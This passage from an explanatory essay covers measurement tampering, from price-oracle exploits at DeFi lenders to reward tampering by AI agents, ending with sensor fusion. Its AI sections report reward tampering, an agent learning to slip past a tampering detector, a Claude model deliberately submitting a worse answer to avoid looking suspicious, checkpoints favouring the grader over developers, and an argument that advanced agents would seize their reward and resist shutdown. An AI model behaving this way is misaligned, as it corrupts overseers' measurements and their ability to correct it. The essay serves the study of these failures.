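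The verifier belonged to Supra, the company that supplied the feed, and Supra repaired it. According to Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, Supra added three checks and said that one of them alone would have prevented the attack. Supra's chief executive said the flaw had been publicly visible for two years. Outside auditors had examined Bonzo's own contracts, but Bonzo's bug bounty excluded other companies' contracts. Bonzo had two feed suppliers, but only Supra priced SAUCE. QuillAudits, a security firm, recommends comparing two sources for every token a lender accepts.

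Bonzo's users fared better than Ostium's investors. Bonzo announced that it would reimburse its users with support from the Hedera Foundation, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*. Supra's chief executive publicly offered to let the attacker keep $100,000 if they returned the rest.

### Averages, change limits and staleness limits

A contract can check a number without knowing where it came from. Developers commonly use three rules for this.

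A time-averaged price is the mean of the readings over a recent period, such as 30 minutes. A change limit restricts how far the price can move between updates, either by moving it part of the way towards the new reading or by discarding the reading. A staleness limit makes the contract refuse a price older than a set age.

Take the $700 loan from the start of this section, with a new price every minute. In one case, the token's true price stays at $100, but the feed falsely reads $50 for two minutes. The 30-minute average then falls no lower than

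$$\frac{28 \times 100 + 2 \times 50}{30} = 96.67,$$

well above the $87.50 at which liquidation begins. A limit of 2 percent a minute lets the price fall to $98 and then to $96.04 before correct readings bring it back up. A staleness limit has no effect, because the false price is fresh.

In another case, the market really crashes. The price falls by $6 a minute for ten minutes and stays at $40. The table shows how the same rules perform if outsiders liquidate the loan as soon as they can. It leaves out their fee. The shortfall is the part of the $700 debt that the deposit no longer covers.

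| Rule | Lowest price used during the false spike | Liquidated by the spike? | When the real crash triggers liquidation | Lenders' shortfall in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | Yes | Minute 3, at a true price of $82 | None |
| 30-minute average | $96.67 | No | Minute 11, at $40 | $300 |
| Moves at most 2% a minute | $96.04 | No | Minute 7, at $58 | $120 |
| Discards any move of more than 5% | $100 | No | Never | $300 |
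| Refuses prices over 10 minutes old | $50 | Yes | Minute 3, at $82 | None |

The rules that protect the borrower from a false spike cost the lenders money in a real crash, because a contract cannot distinguish the two in the first two minutes. Averaging over a shorter period or loosening the limit reduces the lenders' loss, but it also allows a shorter false spike to trigger seizure of the deposit.

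The rule that discards large moves does worst in the crash. It rejects the first reading of $94 because that is 6 percent below $100, then rejects every later reading because the gap keeps growing. Adding a staleness limit would at least stop the contract from lending against the old price, which is the limit's main purpose. Without the limit, if a feed stops at $100 while the market drops to $60, anyone can buy tokens for $60, borrow $80 against each and keep the $20 difference.

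Averages also protect much better against false low prices than false high ones. A price can't fall below zero, so even a reading of zero would have to last four minutes to trigger liquidation in the example. False high prices have no limit, so one that was a trillion times too high, like the one at Bonzo, would make a 30-minute average about 33 billion times too high even if it lasted only a minute.

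A change limit would have done far more there. At 2 percent a minute, the price could have risen by a factor of about 2.4 in 45 minutes, and the attacker's deposit of about $3 would have counted as about $7. Ostium would still have been partly exposed, because the same limit would let a bitcoin price of $60,000 fall to about $54,200 in five minutes, and buying at that price with ten times the stake in borrowed money would roughly double the stake. Both calculations assume that the contract applies the limit. If the feed's operator applies it before signing, an intruder in the operator's systems can skip it.

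An exchange like Ostium can't use a long average either. If its price lagged the market by several minutes, traders could watch the live price elsewhere and buy whenever the exchange's price was lower.

### When the safeguard produces the error

A change limit can itself go wrong, as one did on 10 March 2026 at Aave, a large lending service. The token involved, wstETH, represents ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that its owners have deposited to earn a return. Its value in ether should rise slowly and steadily, so Aave capped how fast the reported rate could grow, a sensible precaution against someone inflating the rate to borrow too much.

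The cap depended on an earlier exchange rate and its date. According to a post-mortem by Chaos Labs, the firm that ran this feed, the two no longer matched because the software could raise the stored rate only gradually, while the date referred to a rate from seven days before. Index.vn's *Aave post mortem details wstETH liquidation wave* reports that the resulting cap was below the true market rate and made the price about 2.85 percent too low.

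Such a small error mattered because Aave lets people borrow a very high share of a deposit's value when the prices of the deposit and the loan normally move together. If the limit is 95 percent, a borrower who owes 94 percent seems to owe 96.8 percent after the error. Outsiders liquidated about 10,938 wstETH, worth some $26 million, from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). The post-mortem promised compensation. In the *Post-Mortem* discussion with Aave's users, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as operator, wherever in the system the original fault lay.

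A strict filter can also leave a contract with no price. CF Benchmarks, which publishes digital currency indices, excludes any exchange whose price differs too much from the others. On 16 July 2026, prices for the TrueFi token diverged so widely that every exchange failed the test. CF Benchmarks' *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) records that the index could not produce a figure. Publishing no figure is less misleading than publishing a bad average, but someone has to decide in advance what a contract should do next. It can keep using the last price, as the old LIBOR contracts would have done, or it can stop. If a lender stops all activity, borrowers can't add to their deposits and outsiders can't liquidate loans that are really failing. Stopping only new loans, as Nostra did in 2025, is usually safer.

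How long a contract can wait to settle depends on what it pays for. An exchange needs a price within seconds, and a lender can perhaps tolerate a few minutes. A bet on yesterday's temperature loses nothing by waiting until the weather service has checked its data. In Paris, a delay of a day or two might have been enough to catch both spikes, since weather enthusiasts noticed them without special access to the sensor.

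## When the agent can influence its own measurement

If someone warmed the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle, that person was not part of the program that paid the bets. An agent can cause a similar false reading itself if its actions affect the instrument, even if it doesn't own the instrument. The heat pump in the first section chills a thermometer just by running, and the grasping robot of 2017 only had to move its gripper in front of a camera.

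The measuring instrument can also be a person. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an automated assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The user gives the ratings freely and the assistant cannot edit them, but it can raise them by getting the user hooked on games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

### Three places to interfere

The 2019 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues describes a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The robot's reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and three rocks, all within reach. The robot can score at most 1 without tampering, but there are three ways it could tamper to score 4.

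- **Changing the reward function.** The robot alters the program that computes its reward, so that rocks add points.
- **Changing the function's inputs.** The program stays intact, but the robot covers the rocks in glitter and the camera counts four diamonds.
- **Changing the feedback.** A person is still teaching the program what to count, and the robot influences the lessons so that it learns to count rocks too.

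In each case the robot pushes everything into the goal area, and its true reward is −2. Everitt and colleagues group the first and third cases together because both end with the wrong reward function. As a partly real example of the first, they describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable enough agent could use it to set its own score from inside the game.

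### When an incentive can exist

Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to find out where an agent might gain from interfering. It shows the agent's decisions, its reward and everything relevant in between, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. Here are two such diagrams for the heating controller, simplified by leaving out the weather's effect on energy use.

```
Thermometer at the airport

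  schedule --> energy used --> score
  weather  --> reading     --> score

Thermometer beside the heat pump

  schedule --> energy used --> score
  schedule --> air by the wall --> reading --> score
  weather  --> reading
```

An agent can gain from influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. The reading beside the heat pump lies on such a path, unlike the airport reading.

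If an instrument affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing it only by making it more informative. A deployer could therefore give the controller one thermometer to guide its choices and score it with another that it cannot tamper with, so that it would have no reason to falsify the first.

A path in the diagram is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. In the invented house, the controller used 70 kilowatt-hours on a day when the expected need was 75. Chilling the thermometer by one degree would raise the expected need to 80, but it would improve the score only if the extra running used less than about 4.7 kilowatt-hours. The diagram also doesn't show whether the controller would ever discover this trick.

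One way to remove the incentive to change the reward function is to have the agent plan with a stored copy of it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the agent learns a model of the world and of its reward, then chooses its policy entirely inside that model, where its trial runs cannot affect the real reward process. But an agent that judges the future by its current reward function may also score higher on that function if nobody corrects it.

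### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to influence its own measurement and use it. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees.

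The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If its reward goes to 1, the second hypothesis was right, and the agent has found a way to get the maximum reward whatever happens in the world. Its designers meant the first hypothesis, but the agent could not have learned that from any past reading. The mirror worlds described earlier posed a similar problem, but this agent can run an experiment.

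The argument rests on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, and plan rationally under uncertainty, including about which experiments are worth running. It must have no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and it must lose little by running the experiment. Its range of actions must be wide enough to include a way to take control of its reward, and it must be able to outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it. A heating controller that can only choose temperatures fails most of these conditions, while an agent with internet access might have a wide enough range of actions.

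Cohen and colleagues go much further. They argue that an agent that controls its reward can always make that control a little more secure, for instance by guarding against people who might switch it off, and that this takes energy and other resources people need. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. They discuss remedies including imitation learning, short planning horizons and quantilisation, but have concerns about each.

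### Reward as a cause of behaviour and as a goal

Critics reply that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming the policy's goal. The training algorithm uses the reward to make some actions more likely and others less so, but the trained system need not represent the reward. If a robot never holds paper in front of its camera during training, training never strengthens that action. Proofs that learning ends in a reward-maximising policy typically assume that the agent tries every action in every situation repeatedly, which no agent does in a complicated world. A system that already pursues something else might avoid tampering because it can foresee the effect, as a person may refuse an addictive drug.

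Policies sometimes pursue neither the reward nor the designers' goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

The reply refutes the claim that every system trained on rewards must come to pursue them. It is a much weaker objection to Cohen and colleagues, whose agent by definition chooses its actions by predicting their reward. The disagreement is largely about which kind of agent future systems will resemble. Language models can learn some forms of tampering by trial and error. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes an experiment with four games that contained loopholes, one of which allowed reward tampering, and the models often learned to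 exploit them without being told to. But a model can learn to exploit a loophole that raises its reward without pursuing reward in general.

### Do later training stages side with the grader?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure that general interest. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot reveal reward-seeking, because whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants, a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to do what the developer wants.

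The researchers therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy read that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other read the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens (word fragments). The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate behaviour it had read about. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

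The method had to set two parties against each other. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's preference, and behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was. The models seemed to infer that users would probably like whatever the grader liked. As a basic check of the two-party version, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

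They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and each figure is based on about 300 attempts. The last column compares the odds of it doing so under the two sets of documents.

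| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In both cases the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership, so the late checkpoint was mostly following the grader's preference over its developer's. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's style preferences during the run. Its preferences between parties other than the grader changed little, which suggests that the late checkpoint was not just more responsive to documents in general. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

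The effects are large, but the o3 results come from a single training run and do not describe the publicly released model, which had safety training. The trend was also stronger on some evaluations than on others, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents.

On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the finding did not replicate when the same method was applied to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this type of training. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to produce the effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all such training makes models side with their graders.

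### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A day earlier, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues had published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which introduces a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. They tested the framework on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

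*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a parallel approach using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be the amount of some trait in an attempt, and $w$ the weight that training gives the attempt, scaled to average 1. The average amount of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

The first term is selection, which spreads the trait if attempts that have it earn more reward than average. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one version of the model to the next. Suppose 10 percent of attempts include a remark about the grader, and these attempts get an average weight of 1.5. Selection alone then raises their share to 15 percent, even if the remark did nothing to earn the reward.

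In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity, holding the second term at zero. The direction in which a feature changed was associated with whether it initially correlated with correct answers, but the size of the change varied between features. The experiment supports the equation, but the researchers did not study reward-seeking.

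Varied training might favor reward-seeking because it leaves fewer attempts to reinforce any one environment's tricks. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts split evenly among environments, and each environment has a special trick that earns points only there. With 10 environments, training can strengthen each trick over 10,000 attempts, but with 10,000 environments, each trick gets only 10. Reward-seeking, which here means working out what the grader checks, can help in all 100,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out extremely rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough.

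But following the instructions works in every environment, just as reward-seeking does. Varied environments should favour both over narrow tricks, and on this reasoning, which of the two training favours depends on how often the grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask for. Buying more environments with faulty graders could therefore be worse than buying a few with good graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and that none is certain to emerge.

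### Scoring an action that the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind changed the learning algorithm so that an agent able to tamper would gain nothing by doing so. They first replace reward with approval. A supervisor rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, and the agent prefers highly rated actions without planning ahead. This removes any reason to prepare for future tampering, but the agent can still gain from an action that corrupts its own rating.

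Their remedy, decoupled approval, separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. Each step goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the situation $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
3. It draws another action $k$, the query, independently from the same policy, and does not carry it out.
4. The supervisor rates $k$, and the rating $\tilde d$ reaches the agent, perhaps corrupted by what $a$ did.
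5. The agent adjusts its policy to make $k$ more or less likely, depending on the rating.

In the version based on policy gradients, a standard way of training neural networks, the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the size of the step.

Suppose an assistant can either do its task, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary learner gets 1 for the task and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the feedback is decoupled, so that the action being rated is chosen independently of the action taken, and let $p$ be the probability that the assistant presses the button. The average rating is then $1 + 10p$ for the task and $10p$ for the button. The task's average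 is higher by 1 for any $p$, because pressing the button inflates both ratings equally.

The general proof is short. If the true rating is $\delta$ and the corruption adds $c$, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The second term splits into a product because the corruption depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The last factor of this product, $\sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the corruption has no effect on the average update.

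### Apples and blocks

The test took place in REALab, a simulated world built by Kumar and colleagues, where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered with if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table leaves out a few of the agents they tested.

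| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on protected true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the best, while policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent with protected rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still moved them in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by accident. The best decoupled agent did no worse. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. Agents trained on approval without decoupling mostly ignored the blocks, but threw them when the route to the apples happened to pass nearby.

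The results come from two training runs per agent, with approval ratings from a very good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, which is harder than judging visible results.

The proof also requires that tampering shift all ratings by the same amount. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. A query about the task then gets 1 and a query about the button gets $10p$, so training favours the button if the assistant presses it more than a tenth of the time, and the task if it presses it less often. An assistant would tamper in this way if it persuaded its user that one particular habit of its own was good. If tampering instead replaces every rating with the same number, the agent learns nothing from the ratings. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption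 of equal shifts is too strong for many real settings, although the method worked in REALab, where the shifts are not exactly equal.

### Detecting tampering

A deployer could also try to detect and penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering in REALab, and it caught every tampered episode from a standard agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the network put the probability of tampering above one half. The new agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, turning back and forth between the blocks. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent of episodes it did so undetected.

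The detector failed because training rewarded behavior that got past it. Uesato and colleagues point out that a deployer can keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the agent. Training then doesn't reward the agent for evading the detector, though a deployer who keeps retraining until an agent passes is again selecting for evasion.

A detector also needs examples, which are hard to get if people cannot tell when tampering has happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) provides four text-based datasets for this problem. Each case has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A small trusted set contains no tampering. In the rest, when all the measurements are positive, either the outcome occurred or something falsified them all. The task is to tell these two situations apart using a language model that can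 predict the measurements but has no labels for the tampered cases.

One of their methods uses failed tampering attempts. If two measurements are positive and a third is negative, something probably interfered, so a program can learn how the model's internal activity in such cases differs from that in trusted cases. It then looks for the same differences in cases where all the measurements agree. Methods like this beat simple baselines on most test sets but fell short of the best possible score. As a next step, Roger and colleagues recommended training agents that actually tamper, since their benchmark tests only detection.

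Højmark and colleagues describe later work that applied internal monitoring to commercial models. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader without saying so in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, such signs increased during training, and when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. But a model can be aware of a grader without tampering, and without known true answers nobody can tell how many cases such a monitor misses.

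Models can also hide tampering. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. The model wrote in its reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A detector that flagged only implausibly high scores would have missed this.

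## Measuring the same thing several times

A heat pump can chill the thermometer beside it but can't easily chill four others on the far sides of the house. Suppose the heating firm hangs five thermometers outside, and they read 16, 16, 16, 17 and 22 degrees, with the last reading higher because that thermometer is in the sun. The mean is 17.4, higher than four of the five readings. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 16. If the sunlit thermometer broke and read 100, the mean would rise to 33 and the median would stay at 16.

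The median of five readings stays within the range of the true readings even if two of the five are false. More generally, if at most $f$ of $2f+1$ readings are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest true readings. The median has $f$ readings on either side of it, so if it were higher than every true reading, it and the $f$ readings above it would all be false, making $f+1$ false readings. The same argument rules out a median lower than every true reading. If three of five readings are false, they can move the median to any value. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question has the same limit, and LIBOR's trimmed average failed in a similar way once a fifth bank colluded.

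This protection sacrifices little accuracy when all five thermometers work. If their errors follow the usual bell curve, the median's typical error is only about 20 percent larger than the mean's. But the method only works if someone has set up the extra measurements. The Paris temperature bets reportedly depended on one sensor, and Nostra had no second price to compare with its false one.

### Learning about a reward from elsewhere

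The learning agents described earlier find out a state's reward only while they are in that state. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues also consider decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can receive a reading of another state's reward. For instance, a supervisor might occasionally evaluate a situation that the agent is not in. (Despite the similar name, this is not the decoupled approval of the previous section.)

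In each state $s$, the agent receives a randomly chosen state $s'$ and a possibly blank reading of that state's reward. As before, some states are known to be safe, and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. Every reading the agent receives in an uncorrupted state is true or blank. The theorem is that the agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every $s'$, it can observe the reward of $s'$ from at least one safe state or from more than $2q$ states.

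The proof is another majority argument. A reading from a safe state is true by assumption. Otherwise at least $2q+1$ states give a reading of $s'$, and at most $q$ of those readings are false. The remaining $q+1$ or more are true, so they all agree, and no false value can appear more than $q$ times. The agent still has to collect the readings. Because it can get from any state to any other, even random wandering will produce every available reading in a finite expected time. The bound in the proof is

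$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3,$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states furthest apart. With 10 states, 4 actions and $D = 5$, this comes to about 21 billion steps. An agent that planned its route would need far fewer, but the theorem is about what is possible and doesn't offer a practical method.

In the paper's small example, there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt.

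| Kind of feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states gave false readings, which the limit rules out. With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only (1, 0). The agent with decoupled feedback was somewhat lucky that the two states' readings agreed, because it could not have told which to believe if they had differed. A guaranteed answer requires more than $2q = 2$ observers, so a third would be enough.

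All this assumes that errors depend on the agent's state when it receives the reading. That assumption fits a faulty sensor or a bad connection, but not a supervisor who misjudges the same situation every time, because the agent receives the same error whatever state it is in.

### Agreement without a trusted collector

Taking a median is easy when one computer collects all the readings. It is harder when several computers receive readings directly and must act on the same value, because a faulty sensor can send 16 to one and 22 to another. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that a system of three processors can't tolerate one faulty processor, though engineers had assumed it could.

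Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explain why with a story about generals and traitors. The same argument applies to a sensor and two controllers, A and B. The controllers must either both open a valve or both keep it shut, and if the sensor works, they must do what it indicates. Suppose A receives "open" from the sensor, but B reports having received "shut". B may be faulty and the sensor may have sent "open" to both, in which case A must open the valve. Or the sensor may be faulty and have sent each controller a different message. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must open the valve in both. By the same reasoning, B must keep the valve shut if it received "shut". So when a faulty sensor sends "open" to A and "shut" to B, A opens the valve and B keeps it shut, even though both controllers are working.

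Adding a third controller solves the problem. Each controller sends the value it received from the sensor to the other two, then takes the majority or median of its three values. If the sensor works and one controller is faulty, each working controller has at least two correct values. If only the sensor is faulty, all three controllers hold the same three values and reach the same result.

In general, coping with $m$ faulty participants takes at least $3m+1$ participants in total. If $3m$ were enough, three participants could each simulate a third of the group and so cope with a single fault, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement requires just as many, so the bound applies even when two temperatures only need to be close. Digital signatures reduce the number Pease and colleagues need to $2m+1$, because two conflicting signed readings prove that the sensor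 is faulty.

### Readings with error margins

The five thermometers may differ in quality, but a median ignores their stated accuracy. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as a range that contains the true value if the sensor is working.

| Thermometer | Reading | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 ± 0.5 | 15.5 to 16.5 |
| B | 16 ± 1 | 15 to 17 |
| C | 16 ± 0.8 | 15.2 to 16.8 |
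| D | 17 ± 0.8 | 16.2 to 17.8 |
| E | 22 ± 1 | 21 to 23 |

If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least $n-f$ of the ranges. The method finds the lowest and highest values that lie in at least that many ranges and returns everything between them. With at most one faulty thermometer, four ranges must overlap, and the answer is 16.2 to 16.5. This is narrower than any single range and excludes the median of 16. Thermometer E's range overlaps with no other, so E must be the faulty one. D must therefore be right, and the temperature must be at least 16.2. If two thermometers could be faulty, the answer would widen to between 15.5 and 16.8.

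When fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the result is never wider than the range of some working sensor. When a third or more are faulty, a faulty sensor with a very wide range can make the result useless. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the result always contains the correct value, provided the limit on faults holds. But the result can jump when a tiny change separates two ranges that were barely touching. Rushby generally prefers a later variant in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result.

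### Sensors that measure different things

Sensors can check one another without measuring the same quantity. Control engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its full state, such as a car's position and speed. Suppose an attacker can falsify any $s$ sensors of a system that obeys known linear equations. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the state can be recovered exactly from readings without random noise if and only if the system stays observable whichever $2s$ sensors are removed.

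The number is $2s$ for a reason similar to the mirror-worlds argument. If the system is not observable without some set of $2s$ sensors, two different states produce identical readings on all the other sensors. In the first state, the attacker makes half of the set read as if the second state were true. In the second state, the attacker makes the other half read as if the first were true, so every reading is the same in both cases.

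A car moving at a constant speed on a straight road is observable with one position sensor, since the change in position gives the speed. Three position sensors can therefore tolerate one attack. Five sensors made up of two position sensors and three speedometers can't, because if an attacker shifts one position reading by 100 metres, the speedometers are consistent with both positions. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) also points out that no system can tolerate attacks on half or more of its sensors. Checking the condition can be laborious, since a direct check for 30 sensors and 5 attacks has to try about 30 million combinations.

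When no good equations relate the sensors to each other, a trained model can supply the relationships. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on traffic data from several cities to reconstruct corrupted readings before they reach a traffic-signal controller. The model uses the remaining sensors, the last few readings and the previous signal setting. In simulations based on real traffic, average travel time was 6.77 percent lower under attack than with an earlier reconstruction method, and 12.75 percent lower when sensors were missing. Li and colleagues also switched off six of 12 detector channels in an hour of real roadside data, and the model recovered much of the missing pattern. Processing takes about 38 milliseconds, well within a one-second control cycle.

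Some of the results behind the averages were bad. The model did worse than the earlier method on one set of New York data with missing sensors. With half the sensors missing in the Chinese cities, ordinary fixed-time signals, which don't use sensors, did better than controllers using the reconstructed readings in 6 of 15 combinations of traffic data and controller. The method also needs a separate detector to flag bad readings. In one simulated network with half the readings missing, average travel time fell from 704 seconds to 386 when the detector found 80 percent of the missing channels, and to 485 when it found 60 percent. Li and colleagues did not test a detector that raises false alarms, which could lead the model to replace good readings with estimates.

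### Shared causes

All these methods limit the number of false readings, and the limit is only believable if the sources fail separately. Suppose each of three price feeds is false 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are false at once is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about once in 3,400 readings. Now suppose the feeds buy data from a common supplier, whose errors make all three false together. If the supplier fails with probability $c$ and each feed otherwise fails by itself with probability $p$, the chance becomes

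$$c + (1-c)\left(3p^2(1-p) + p^3\right).$$

The table keeps each feed's total failure rate at 1 percent and changes only how much of it comes from the supplier.

| Share of each feed's failures caused by the supplier | Chance that at least two feeds are false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

If even a tenth of each feed's errors come from a shared supplier, the system is wrong about four times as often as it would be with independent feeds. If half do, it is wrong 17 times as often. Buying more feeds that use the same supplier hardly helps, because in the third row the supplier alone makes the system wrong 0.5 percent of the time. A deployer who checks only each feed's own record would see no difference between the rows.

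### Graders that make the same mistakes

Language-model graders share causes too, since developers train them on similar text by similar methods. If $J$ graders have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average score is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. No number of such models could be worth more than about 2.6.

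All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. On a second set of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That probably makes the panel look somewhat worse than it would on questions with clear answers.

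*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often, so using better models may not fix the problem.

Correlations between pairs of measurements don't fully determine how often a group of them will fail together either. Suppose three graders each misjudge two of four answers, and each pair shares exactly one mistake. If all three misjudge the first answer and each misjudges a different one of the others, the majority is wrong once. If each pair shares a different mistake and everyone judges the fourth answer correctly, the majority is wrong three times, although the pairwise correlations are the same. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that all the models failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a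 model based on correlations predicted. In a set of graduate-level science questions, it found none that all the models got wrong. A deployer therefore has to count joint failures directly, on the kind of task that matters.

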